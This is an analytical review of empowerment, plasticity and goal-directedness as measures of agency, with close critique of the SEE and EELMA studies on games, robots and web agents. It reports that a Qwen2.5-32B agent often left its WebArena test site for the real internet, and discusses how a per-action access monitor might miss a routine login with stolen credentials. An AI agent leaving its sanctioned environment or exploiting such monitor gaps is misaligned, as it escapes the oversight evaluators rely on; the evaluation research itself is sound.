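The tests covered a survival game, a simulated four-legged "ant" in an arena with a ball, and a robot gripper with three blocks. Crafter gives the agent 1,345 numbers per observation and a choice of 17 actions. In each test, Ji and colleagues chose which variables the classifier would see:

| Test | Variables that count | Where the potential policy leads | What the skills do |
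|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 12 inventory features | To a state with more materials and tools | Build, mine and craft |
| Ant | All 42 variables | To the centre of the arena | Walk away in different directions |
| AntSoccer | Position of the ball (2 numbers) | To the ball | Kick the ball in different directions |
| BuilderBench | Positions of the blocks (9 numbers) | To a place behind the blocks | Knock the blocks in different directions |

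Besides keeping control over health and hunger out of the Crafter score, Ji and colleagues wanted to stop the agent from scoring highly by controlling other things that don't matter. The choice of what to score strongly affected behaviour in Ant and AntSoccer, where the same body in the same arena ignored the ball in one test and sought it out in the other.

In Crafter, the agents completed seven to eight of the game's 22 achievements per episode after a billion training steps, without any reward for doing so. With the same amount of training, the best earlier method without external rewards completed about 5.5. The agents collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training, they surrounded themselves with plants and tables as a kind of house at night, when enemies appear. They also learned to dodge or kill zombies and skeletons, since an agent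 loses all control when it dies. An agent trained only to survive learned to avoid danger but not to craft more complex items.

Ji and colleagues compared SEE with Latent-GCE and the method of Mohamed and Rezende in the continuous tests. Agents using either older method barely moved in Ant and failed to approach the ball consistently in AntSoccer. When the Latent-GCE agent did reach the ball, it kicked the ball into a corner, where there are fewer ways to move it. In BuilderBench, agents using either older method disturbed the blocks but didn't stay near them. The comparison isn't exact, because the older methods measure open-loop empowerment and Ji and colleagues had to write much of the code for those methods. Their code reproduced the earlier pendulum results, which suggests that it works as intended.

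Removing or changing parts of SEE worsened its results. When the skills and the potential policy were trained in separate episodes, the agent no longer reached the centre in Ant or the blocks in BuilderBench. With a more flexible classifier, the ball in AntSoccer visited only 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 under the full method.

### How far the estimate may be from capacity

The experiments mainly show that SEE finds useful behaviour. None of these environments has a known capacity, so nobody can say how many bits too low the estimates are.

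Some of the limits come from the settings. SEE normalises the classifier's score for the true skill against 1,024 candidates, so no step can score more than log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If each of the 12 inventory features could take ten values, the capacity could be as high as 12 log₂ 10, or about 40 bits. In Crafter, the discount factor of 0.95 also means that the measured outcome is on average only 20 steps ahead, although the skills run for up to 900 steps. A plan whose results appear only after several hundred steps would hardly affect the score.

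The estimate can also be too high. The chain of inequalities requires the exact value function, but SEE uses a neural network's approximation. In the continuous tests, it also relabels old data with different skills, which Ji and colleagues say introduces bias. Their proof that training steadily improves the bound assumes a perfect classifier, which they note doesn't hold in practice.

An evaluator could restore the lower bound by freezing the skills and the classifier, running fresh episodes from the chosen state, and averaging the normalised scores directly. This would keep the value function's errors out of the estimate, but it would not find better skills that training had missed.

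The estimates can also be a poor measure of how well the search worked. The flexible classifier gave higher estimates in Ant, although the agent behaved worse. In Crafter, estimates collapsed for a version that ignored which state a skill started from, although the agent made many achievements. Omitting the normalisation produced more than nine achievements, but the value function then no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. SEE therefore omits the normalisation for the first 30 per cent of training, phases it in over the next 50 per cent, and applies it fully only in the last 20 per cent, so estimates from the earlier stages don't measure the same quantity as the final ones.

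In continuous environments, a classifier can also inflate the score by detecting tiny movements, so Ji and colleagues add noise to its input states. They also track practical measures such as the distance to the ball, because a high information score doesn't guarantee meaningful behaviour. An evaluator would need similar task-specific checks.

### Searching with a fixed pretrained model

SEE starts with untrained policies and changes their weights throughout the search, so its final score is for the agent it has created. Applying the same training to a pretrained language model would measure what a modified version could do, not what the model can do as it stands. That may be useful if the concern is that someone will retrain the model.

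To measure the existing model, an evaluator would have to keep its weights fixed, use instructions as the skill labels, and search for a set of instructions that produce distinguishable results. Since text is discrete, the search could use reinforcement learning to train a separate prompt generator, much as Tsur and colleagues trained their source of symbols. Each candidate instruction would need many runs from the same starting state. In Crafter, the program could copy a game state and try new skills from it. An evaluator can also copy the state of a virtual machine, but not that of a live website or a human correspondent.

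The number of runs would be a serious obstacle. At one second per action, a billion steps would take a single language-model agent about 32 years, or a thousand copies running in parallel about 12 days. A smaller search would take less time, but a low score would then be even less reliable evidence that the model is weak.

The prompts also need limits. If they can contain long strings for the model to type, the search can find a prompt that includes attack code the model could never have written itself. Any model that copies text accurately would then get the same high score, and the score would again reflect the model's permissions instead of its abilities. An evaluator could require short prompts that state a goal but not how to reach it, and count only results that the model couldn't produce by copying from the prompt.

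## Measurements on language-model agents

Searching for everything an unmodified language model can do would take an enormous number of runs. Song and colleagues presented a method that avoids this search at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents) estimates the influence an agent exerted in runs it has completed. This is the agent's effective empowerment, so the scores may be far below the channel capacity.

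The project began at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. An early summary, MATS's *EELMA* (2025), describes the aim as measuring how much power language-model agents have, out of concern that they may come to seek it. The conference version puts more weight on general ability, and in it Song and colleagues compare the score to an assessment of an athlete's versatility rather than results in a single sport.

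### From recorded text to a score

The raw material is a set of triples taken from the recorded runs: a state s, the action a that the agent took there, and a state s₊ from later in the same run. All three are text, such as the contents of a web page and a command to click a button. The program picks the later state with the random stopping time described earlier, so most are a few steps ahead and some are much further. It then does the following:

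1. A pretrained language model turns each text into an embedding, and a small trainable network compresses this to 32 numbers.
2. An encoder φ processes the starting state alone, and then the starting state and action together, after adding their embeddings.
3. A second encoder ψ processes the later state.
4. Multiplying the codes gives two scores, f₀ = φ(s)·ψ(s₊) and f₁ = φ(s,a)·ψ(s₊).
5. InfoNCE trains both critics to pick out the true later state from a batch of 256, in which the wrong answers come from other runs.
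6. The estimate is the average of f₁ − f₀ over the triples.

The first critic estimates how much information the starting state gives about the future, and the second estimates how much the state and action give together. Subtracting the first estimate from the second leaves what the action adds. Mukherjee and colleagues used the same identity for conditional mutual information.

The score covers one action at a time, such as a click or a move in a game. A ten-step plan therefore counts as ten separate choices, each with its own influence on what follows. This partly explains why the scores below are mostly fractions of a bit, even though the agents take long sequences of actions.

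### Residual bias and negative estimates

InfoNCE leaves an unknown factor in each critic's density ratio, as Ryu and colleagues pointed out. With perfect training, the two scores are:

f₁ = log [p(s₊|s,a) / p(s₊)] + c₁(s,a)

f₀ = log [p(s₊|s) / p(s₊)] + c₀(s)

Their average difference is the mutual information plus the average of c₁ − c₀. Song and colleagues concede that these terms cancel only partly, which leaves a bias. If the factor in the second critic were on average 7 per cent larger than in the first, the estimate would be 0.1 bits too high. This error is small for an agent with 10 bits of influence, but it is larger than many of the differences between models in these experiments.

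Some estimates are negative, which mutual information can't be. Song and colleagues attribute this to small samples and imperfect critics, and describe the estimate as a lower bound that has fallen below zero. But the reported number is the difference between two critics' raw outputs, not the InfoNCE bound itself, so it isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound and isn't subject to the 8-bit ceiling that a batch of 256 would impose. Errors can push it up as easily as down. A negative estimate must be too low by at least its absolute value.

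### The argument that influence tracks reward

Song and colleagues support their use of the score as a measure of ability with a theorem. They adapt it from Myers, Ellis and colleagues, who developed the argument in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) for a machine that helps a person without knowing what the person wants. EELMA puts the language model in the person's place. For a discount factor close to 1, the theorem is:

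√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Here E is the effective empowerment and β is the agent's rationality, which measures how strongly it favours actions with a higher expected reward. J is the agent's expected discounted reward plus 1/β times the entropy of its actions. The proof first shows that, over a long enough horizon, the influence of the actions on later states can't exceed the information that the actions carry about the reward. It then shows that J limits that information. The theorem depends on three assumptions, none of which fits the experiments well.

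The first assumption is that every way of spreading a fixed amount of reward over the states is equally likely. Under this assumption, the most valuable of the 81 configurations in the four-disk Tower of Hanoi would hold about 6 per cent of the total reward on average, but in the game the agents played, one target configuration holds all of it. Web tasks are further from the assumption, because people wrote them to reach a few useful outcomes among a vast number of possible pages.

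The second assumption is that the agent has some chance of reaching every state. This holds in the Tower of Hanoi, where a series of legal moves connects any two configurations. It fails in a grid world where immovable boxes wall the agent in, unless the list of states excludes the squares outside. It is also doubtful on a website, where an agent can't always undo an order or a message, and a weak agent may never get past the login page.

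The third is Boltzmann rationality, meaning that the probability of a series of actions rises exponentially with its expected reward. Suppose an agent solves the four-disk Tower of Hanoi perfectly, except that it always swaps the second and third rods when it reads the target. Its moves depend on the target as closely as a correct solver's do, so it gets the same score if all targets are equally likely. But it aims for the right configuration only when the target has all four disks on the first rod, which is one of the 81 possible targets. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove in general that relabelling the goals leaves the mutual information unchanged, even if the agent then attains none of them.

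The entropy term weakens the theorem even where all three assumptions hold. Written out, the inequality is:

√E ≤ (β/e) × reward + (1/e) × entropy

The entropy here is the discounted total over all the agent's actions, in nats. An empowerment of 0.2 bits, typical of the text games, requires a right-hand side of 0.37, which an entropy of about 1 nat can supply without any reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is only 0.1 nats per action, and for a fixed entropy per action the total grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. The theorem therefore can't rule out that an agent with a high score acts at random and earns no reward.

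Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an agent able to attain many mutually exclusive goals must have a minimum amount of influence, and that this minimum rises with the agent's success rate. Capable agents with varied goals should therefore score at or above some minimum. But an agent can have influence without attaining its goals, so experiments are needed to determine whether agents with high scores also earn high rewards.

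### Grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi

The text games are small enough to check the estimates by counting transitions in the recorded runs. Song and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini in five-by-five grid worlds and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Tower of Hanoi, and asked each to reach a randomly chosen goal. As expected, EELMA's scores in the grid worlds were lowest when fixed boxes confined the agent to two squares, higher when there was a way out, and highest when the agent could move the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, scores were higher when the disks were spread over several rods, which allows more moves.

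The estimates matched the pattern of the counted values more accurately than their level. In Gridworld, the mean estimate was 0.149 bits, 11 per cent above the 0.134 bits found by counting. In the Tower of Hanoi, it was 0.223 bits, 24 per cent below the 0.295 bits found by counting. These percentages are approximate because the counts have sampling errors of their own.

Counting works only when the same state always produces the same text. To see what happens otherwise, Song and colleagues had a small language model rewrite each observation in varied wording. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error per state, in bits, measured against counts from the original wording:

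| Method | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.056 | 0.158 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.048 | 0.127 |
| Counting, varied wording | 0.302 | 0.438 |

When the wording varies, nearly every description of a state is unique. The record then contains only one action for each description, so there is no other action to compare it with and counting detects no influence. In Gridworld, the mean estimate from counting fell from 0.134 bits to 0.011 bits. EELMA's mean estimate barely changed, at 0.155 bits, because its embeddings place different descriptions of the same position close together.

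The Tower of Hanoi result is doubtful. The table's typical error of 0.127 bits suggests that EELMA handled the rewording, but the paper also reports that its mean estimate fell to 0.025 bits, compared with a true value of 0.295. If the mean is 0.27 bits too low, the typical error over the same states can't be only 0.127 bits. The two figures might weight the states differently, but the paper describes the method as much less robust in the Tower of Hanoi. It links the decline to rewritten descriptions that did not preserve the positions of the disks, which no estimator could recover from those descriptions.

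The result also depended on how Song and colleagues trained the embedding model. On the reworded Gridworld, the error was 0.107 bits when they left the model's weights unchanged and 0.056 bits when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Training collapsed when they adjusted all the original weights or just the last two layers. The smallest of three embedding models gave the lowest error. Researchers can't use error to choose among these options on a website, because the correct values aren't known there as they are in a game like Gridworld.

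Song and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate empowerment directly from a description of each state and its recorded transitions. Its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high. But the comparison is unfair, because the prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10 and gave 3.25 and 4.80 as examples of good answers, while the true values were fractions of a bit.

### What changed the scores in the games

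Removing the instruction to reason step by step before each move had the clearest effect. Song and colleagues found that the score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Rewards fell too, which suggests that the agents became less able to steer towards a goal. But reasoning also adds randomness, because the model samples a new chain of thought each time and may then choose a different move. Comparing repeated runs with the same goal would show how much of the fall in the score came from reduced randomness and how much from the agents' reduced ability to steer.

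Giving the agent a memory of its last three steps raised the score in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family scored higher than smaller ones, but the Gemma and Llama models showed no clear trend with size. Across these variations, the score correlated strongly with the average discounted reward, which is lower when the agent takes longer to reach a goal.

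Both quantities fell when Song and colleagues made the games harder by increasing the number of boxes in a four-by-four grid from four to seven and the number of disks in the tower from three to five. The agents' effective empowerment also fell relative to the maximum that Blahut–Arimoto gave. An agent that gets stuck or repeats illegal moves would produce such a gap, because it leaves many of its options unused. An agent that always plays the same good move would too, so the rewards are needed to tell the two apart.

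### Four websites and three models

WebArena is a benchmark of working copies of websites, in which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues used four of its sites: a code-hosting service (GitLab), a copy of the discussion site Reddit, a shop, and the shop's administration panel. They report strong correlations (0.83 to 0.94) between empowerment and discounted reward on three of the four.

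They label these coefficients as Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. But with three models and no ties, a Spearman correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and with four it must be a multiple of 0.2. Neither allows 0.83 or 0.94. The published values match the ordinary Pearson correlation for OpenAI's three models, without the fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives each model's success rate and score in bits, followed by the Pearson correlations of the scores with two measures of performance:

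| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 | With discounted reward | With success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11.1%, 0.42 | 14.4%, 0.51 | 12.2%, 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Reddit | 4.7%, 0.42 | 14.2%, 0.71 | 17.1%, 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Shop administration | 9.3%, 0.36 | 14.8%, 0.46 | 17.0%, 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Shop | 15.5%, 0.50 | 12.8%, 0.69 | 15.0%, 0.55 | −0.11 | −0.99 |

Three points are very few for a correlation. Two unrelated sets of three normally distributed numbers have a correlation, positive or negative, of at least 0.94 more than a fifth of the time and at least 0.83 more than a third of the time. The true rank correlations with discounted reward are 0.5 for GitLab, 0.5 for Reddit, 1 for shop administration and −0.5 for the shop.

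The mismatch between success rate and score is clearest on the Reddit tasks, where o3 had the highest success rate of the three models and the lowest score. It had only a few more successes than GPT-4o (18 against 15), but it succeeded more than three times as often as GPT-4o-mini and still scored slightly lower.

Speed accounts for part of the mismatch. On Reddit, o3 took about 20 steps to complete a task successfully and GPT-4o about 14, so o3 received a lower discounted reward even though it succeeded more often. EELMA averages over all the steps of a run, so steps that change little also lower the score. Across the twelve results, with each site's average subtracted, the EELMA score has a correlation of 0.71 with discounted reward but only 0.14 with success rate. The 0.71 correlation depends heavily on GPT-4o, which had the highest EELMA score on all four sites and the highest discounted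 reward on three.

Song and colleagues suggest that the shopping tasks were different because they required reasoning about prices, so control over the site did not limit performance. This seems plausible, and it points to a general gap in the measure. A WebArena agent answers a question by stopping and stating its answer, which does not change the website. Two agents that visit the same pages have the same effect on the site, even if only one of them understands what it reads.

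The error margins for the web scores come from training the estimator three times on the same recorded runs, so they also leave out variation between sets of runs. With about 100 to 190 benchmark tasks per model on each site, a new set of runs could change the scores by more than retraining does.

### Comparison with simpler measures of variety

An agent that visits many pages will often have a high empowerment score, so a simple count of pages might work just as well. Song and colleagues compared EELMA with five such measures. They pooled 16 results from WebArena (four models on four sites) and six from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to help a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The table gives Spearman correlations with discounted reward:

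| Measure | WebArena | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (EELMA) | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of the states visited | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Entropy of the actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Share of states covered | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of the run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Share of visited states that were new | −0.38 | 0.60 |

EELMA has the highest correlation in both columns and is the only one of the six that is clearly positive in both. This is the best evidence that it detects something beyond variety, but it is weak. A correlation of 0.39 or stronger would arise by chance in about one in seven samples of 16 independent pairs, and these pairs aren't independent because they share models and sites. About 7 per cent of random orderings of six results would give a correlation of 0.71 or more. Song and colleagues describe empowerment as a reliable predictor of performance on standard tasks, which is a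 stronger claim than these figures support.

Pooling also mixes comparisons between sites with comparisons between models on the same site. A site with more links and forms may give every agent a higher score, regardless of ability. All three OpenAI models scored high on the shop, for instance. An evaluator choosing between two models would normally run both on the same site, so the comparison within a site matters more, but each within-site correlation uses only three or four models.

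In τ-bench's airline tasks, empowerment rose with performance across three sizes of Qwen2.5. It failed to track performance in the retail tasks, where the models completed almost nothing and smaller ones had high empowerment because they made a wide variety of invalid tool calls. Such calls count toward empowerment whenever they lead to distinguishable results. If a misspelt product number produces one error message and a missing address another, the agent controls which message it sees, even though it has done nothing for the customer.

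Qwen2.5-32B failed differently in WebArena, leaving the test site for pages on the real internet in 43 of its 106 Reddit runs, more than twice the rate of any other model. Of those visits, 57 per cent were to the real Reddit and 18 per cent to Reddit's help pages. Song and colleagues call this jailbreaking, but they explain it as confusion between the copy and the original. The outside pages look unlike anything on the test site, so choosing between staying and leaving can count as considerable influence without helping with the task. That would be an error in a score of ability. But safety evaluators have reason to notice when an agent leaves its test environment, and a benchmark might record only that it failed the task.

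### Entering a password

Song and colleagues also tested whether the score could be used to detect when an agent gains access. WebArena normally logs the agent in automatically. They removed this step for the shop's administration panel, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20.

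The researchers then calculated a score for each typing action, by averaging f₁ − f₀ over the states that followed it. After averaging within each run, valid entries scored 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094. Without that first averaging, the means were:

| Entry | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 bits (458 entries) | 0.170 bits (22 entries) |
| Password | 0.210 bits (244 entries) | −0.152 bits (265 entries) |

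The gap was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames. The estimator had no information about what a password was or that logging in mattered, so this is a success for a method without a list of goals. The result depended on the same data as the ability score, and the benchmark gave no reward for logging in.

How to interpret the gap is less clear. The exact value of a per-action score is the divergence D(a) from the Blahut–Arimoto calculation, with the average taken over the agent's own behaviour. It measures how far an action's results differ from the usual results in that state, not whether they give the agent more control. Of the 509 password entries, 244 were valid. If all 509 had started from the same page and only the next page counted, the exact scores would have been 1.06 bits for a valid password and 0.94 for an invalid one. If nine attempts in ten had succeeded,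 each failure would have scored 3.3 bits and each success 0.15.

These figures are only an illustration, because the real calculation covers more future steps and an agent that fails may try again. But they show why a monitor based on per-action scores could raise more alarms about an unusual failure than about a routine login with stolen credentials. To measure a gain in access, an evaluator would do better to compare the potential empowerment of the states before and after the login.

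Valid usernames had the highest scores in the table, even though a username alone doesn't give an agent access to anything. One explanation is that an agent that types the right username has probably also read the right password. The login page doesn't show what the agent has read, so typing the username helps predict the later states. If so, the score partly reflects prediction instead of influence, as with the agent that had read a weather forecast missing from the log. Including the agent's memory and reading history in the state would reduce this effect.

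It is also unclear how much initiative the login required. The standard WebArena prompt that Song and colleagues reproduce includes the location of the page that lists the credentials. If the modified test used the same prompt, the agent was following directions to a password it was meant to use. In that case, the test would still show that the score responds to a login, but not that the agent sought power nobody had offered it.

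A difference between two average scores isn't enough for a working monitor, because individual scores can vary widely around their mean, and the operator has to choose a threshold and know how many harmless actions exceed it. The calculation also uses states that come after the action, so it suits reviewing logs better than stopping an action in progress. For known risks such as logins, a website's access records already show who got in and when. EELMA would be more useful for types of access that nobody had thought to record, but that use is harder to test because the researcher has to know the right answer in advance.

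### Varied tasks as the source of variation

EELMA's calculation does not require goals, but the agents in the recorded runs have many. Song and colleagues define an action's influence given the state, and they treat the prompt, which contains the task, as separate from the state. Differences in behaviour between tasks therefore count as the agent's influence, as they did for the obedient agent with four buttons when the evaluator left the task out.

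In the Tower of Hanoi, most configurations allow three legal moves, and the best one depends on the target. Over many runs with random targets, a perfect solver makes different moves from the same configuration and gets a positive score. If every run had the same target and the solver always chose the same best move, its score would be 0, even though it would be no less capable.

Varying the tasks doesn't guarantee varied behaviour, either. The 81 targets could in principle supply 6.3 bits, but with only three legal moves, the first move can convey at most 1.58 bits. Many targets must therefore share the same first move. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the term goal-policy aliasing for cases where distinct goals lead to the same behaviour throughout. They show that the variety of behaviours, not the variety of goals, limits what an observer can learn.

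The score depends on the mix of tasks as much as on their number. With the four buttons, an obedient agent scores 2 bits if the tasks name each light equally often. If 97 per cent of the tasks name the first light and 1 per cent name each of the others, the same agent scores 0.24 bits.

In WebArena, Song and colleagues had language models generate additional random goals to increase variety. They included the resulting runs in the empowerment estimates but not in the rewards. This is a sensible way to reveal more of what an agent can do, since the original tasks might exercise only part of a site. It also means that each correlation compares empowerment and reward measured on different sets of tasks, and that the design of the goal generator partly determines the empowerment score.

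Recorded robot data show the same dependence. Garg and colleagues estimated empowerment from existing recordings of AntSoccer, a simulated ant with a ball. In one set of recordings, the ant dribbled the ball in nearly every run where it came near it. When the researchers made their method stay close to the recorded behaviour, estimated empowerment dropped exactly at the ball, where the ant should have had the most control. With a looser constraint, the estimate peaked at the ball again.

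An evaluator can reduce the ambiguity by giving every model the same tasks, starting states and sampling settings, then reporting two scores, one with the task in the state and one without. The difference between the scores would come from the agent's response to its tasks, as with the four buttons, and the rest could be useful flexibility or randomness. This requires several runs of each task and would probably take more compute than the single run that benchmarks often use.

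### An adaptation to robots, and newer agents

The same robot work provides the closest thing to an independent test of the method. Garg and colleagues adapted EELMA from text to continuous movements and compared it and similar estimators with their own. The version whose score is the difference between two critics' outputs produced a reasonable but noisy map of a maze that captured only the coarser trends. A related estimator that used the Donsker–Varadhan bound gave almost unbounded values.

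Garg and colleagues trained their two critics to classify pairs as true or shuffled, which fixes the scale that InfoNCE leaves open, so the noise must have had another cause, such as the limited recordings. The comparison is a limited test of EELMA because they were looking for potential empowerment, and they note that effective empowerment can be a very weak bound on it. They also judged the maps by whether the peaks fell where one would expect. The experiment included no language models, so it provides no evidence on whether the score tracks an agent's ability to complete tasks.

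The language models that Song and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and the OpenAI models completed at most 17 per cent of the benchmark tasks on any of the four sites. At that level, a higher empowerment score may largely reflect whether an agent makes any progress or gets stuck in a loop, like the agent that the paper uses to illustrate low empowerment. Agents that complete most of their tasks would differ in other ways, such as how directly they work and how consistently they choose the same route. If an agent always completed each task by the same route, its score would come entirely from the differences between the tasks.

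## Whether influence over observations amounts to agency

Even an exact measurement of empowerment gives only the number of bits that pass, or could pass, from actions to observations. The best argument for calling this agency also requires plasticity, which is influence from observations to actions. A machine isn't responding to its situation if it ignores all its inputs, and it isn't acting on that situation if its outputs change nothing. Abel and colleagues therefore suggest that plasticity and empowerment are together necessary and sufficient for agency, though they offer this as speculation and leave the full conceptual analysis to later work. The condition is appealing because it assumes nothing about goals, minds or materials, so the same test applies to a bacterium, a robot and a language model.

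### Plasticity as empowerment in reverse

Plasticity is the directed information from observations to later actions. If the agent acts first at each step, it is:

P = Σ I(O(1:i−1); Aᵢ | A(1:i−1)), for i = 2 to n

An agent that plays out a fixed sequence of actions has zero plasticity, and so does one that always draws its actions from the same distribution. A deterministic agent can have high plasticity, because a rule such as "stop if the light is red" makes the action depend entirely on the observation. An evaluator can calculate plasticity in one environment or take the maximum over a set of environments.

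Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. An agent is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next action, and an environment does the same for the next observation. Swapping "action" and "observation" turns one definition into the other. The environment's outputs are the agent's inputs, so the environment's influence on the agent and the agent's sensitivity to the environment have the same formula. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's plasticity is Bob's effective empowerment.

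The two quantities also limit each other. They add up to the mutual information between actions and observations, which can't exceed the entropy of either. Over n steps:

E + P ≤ n × log₂ m, where m is the number of possible actions or of possible observations, whichever is smaller

(The published version measures a window as its last step minus its first. This gives a limit of 0 for a single step, although one press of a switch can convey 1 bit.)

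Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. Chance alone controls the light in the room at one end, and the lever's influence grows from room to room until it has full control at the other end. Suppose each lever has two positions, and in the middle room the light follows the lever half the time and a coin toss otherwise. A mouse that sets this lever at random has 0.19 bits of empowerment per step and no plasticity. A mouse that copies the light's last state has 0.81 bits of plasticity and no effective empowerment. The best achievable scores are 0 bits of empowerment and 1 bit of plasticity in the room that chance controls, and 1 bit of empowerment and 0 bits of plasticity in the room that the lever controls.

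The trade-off matters only near the limit, which can be thousands of bits per step for an agent that writes long commands and reads long pages. If such an agent scores only a fraction of a bit, it could increase both quantities at once.

Lucas and Precup show how to compute highly plastic behaviour in a small world. They use a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations that may follow it:

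V(s,a) = max E[log (π(a′|s,a,s′) / q(a′|s,a)) + γV(s′,a′)], over policies π

Here s and a are the previous state and action, s′ is the new state and a′ is the next action. The denominator q is the probability of a′ for someone who hasn't seen the new state, so the logarithm is large when the new state makes the next action much easier to predict. Lucas and Precup prove that repeated updates converge to a single solution, and that at least one optimal policy is deterministic because the quantity being maximised is convex in the policy. However, the equation uses only one step of history, and policies with the same value under it can differ in total plasticity.

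In one test, their agent could enter a room where its moves worked normally or one where every move took it to a random cell, and it went to the random room. This is correct under the formula, since only the random room offers anything unpredictable to react to, but it shows that an agent can have high plasticity without learning anything useful. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) also distinguishes reacting from learning, and recommends reporting plasticity alongside a measure of how much the agent's internal parameters change. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) describes the opposite problem. If a deterministic agent's memory already determines the hidden state of the world, its observations give it no new information and this kind of plasticity disappears, so a strict test would not count it as an agent.

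### Four test cases

In ordinary use, an agent is something that acts for a purpose and adjusts what it does to achieve it. The table compares this with the scores of four simple systems, in bits per step:

| System | Potential empowerment | Effective empowerment | Plasticity | Agent in ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat that turns a heater on or off | Up to 1 | 0 | Up to 1 | Doubtful |
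| Generator that displays a random number from 0 to 255 | 8 | 8 | 0 | No |
| Deterministic chess program choosing Black's first move | 4.3 | 0 | Up to 4.3 | Usually yes |
| Helmsman who cancels out one of four currents | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |

A thermostat's effective empowerment is 0 because the temperature fully determines what it does. This result fits the reluctance to call a thermostat an agent, but for the wrong reason. If its relay failed at random once in a hundred switches, its effective empowerment could rise to 0.08 bits per step, and the fault would make it an agent by this measure. By potential empowerment, even a working thermostat counts as an agent, because turning the heater on has different results from leaving it off.

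Tsiokos requires at least two feasible policies that lead to distinguishable futures, which would exclude a thermostat with a fixed setting because it has only one policy. People choose the positions of its dial, so counting those as alternative policies would risk mistaking outside structure for choice, which Tsiokos warns against. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) instead requires that the system transform its input in a way that can't be undone, and that the transformation be able to change over time. A simple thermostat meets the first condition, because it turns many temperatures into one command, but it fails the second because it always follows the same rule.

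The random number generator is the strongest agent in the table if agency is measured by empowerment alone. The plasticity condition correctly excludes it, but that condition is easy to satisfy. Suppose the generator is connected to a light sensor that is lit at random half the time, and it draws only even numbers when the sensor is lit and only odd numbers otherwise. It then has 1 bit of plasticity and 7 bits of effective empowerment, so it passes both parts of the test even though it has no more purpose than before.

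A chess program playing Black has 20 legal first moves, so its potential empowerment is log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. It always plays the move it calculates to be best, so its effective empowerment is 0. Its plasticity depends on the opponent, and is also 0 if White is another deterministic program. In that case neither program counts as an agent by these measures, however well they play.

Each minute, one of four equally likely currents pushes on a boat, and the helmsman applies the rudder setting that keeps it on course. The same rudder could hold the boat on any of four courses, which gives 2 bits of potential empowerment. The boat never leaves its course, so the effective empowerment is 0. A careless helmsman who chose one of the three wrong settings at random in one minute out of ten would have an effective empowerment of 0.63 bits, so the measure increases with the errors that a careful agent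 tries to avoid.

Potential empowerment suits the helmsman better. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that an agent with more options has more ways to avoid states that would damage it. On this account, a careful agent keeps options available even when it isn't using them.

The test becomes very weak if it uses only potential scores. Potential empowerment is the same for every agent in a given environment, and potential plasticity is a maximum over environments, so it doesn't depend on which one the agent is in. A system then passes if it would respond to some environment and its own environment would respond to some agent, which is true of almost any working control device.

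### Agency as the pursuit of goals

What the helmsman has and the modified generator lacks is a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system if doing so helps us to predict its behaviour. They start from a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, and compare two predictions of each action. One assumes that the agent favours actions with higher expected utility, and the other gives every action the same probability:

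MEG = max E[log π_β(a|s) − log (1/|A|)], over β

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The policy π_β is Boltzmann-rational, and β sets how strongly it favours higher utility. Because MEG uses the best-fitting β, an agent can count as goal-directed without being perfectly competent.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Its MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. The score would be 1 bit if the mouse always moved towards the cheese and 0 if it moved at random. Effective empowerment reverses this ranking, with 0.72 bits for the first mouse, 0 for the mouse that always moves towards the cheese and 1 bit for the random one. For each mouse, the two scores add up to 1 bit. More generally, if both calculations use the same observations, the sum can't exceed log₂ |A| per decision, because MEG is high when the observations make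 the action predictable, while effective empowerment requires the action to remain uncertain.

Potential empowerment still matters in this account. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is 0 for any utility function that the agent's actions can't affect, so an agent needs some ability to influence an outcome in order to pursue it, though that ability is far from sufficient.

MEG handles most of the four cases well. The random number generator scores 0, and the helmsman scores the maximum of 2 bits per step. The thermostat also scores the maximum for the goal of keeping the room at its set temperature, so MEG doesn't settle the doubtful case. MacDermott and colleagues themselves point out another oddity. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores the same as one that always runs towards it, because both are equally predictable.

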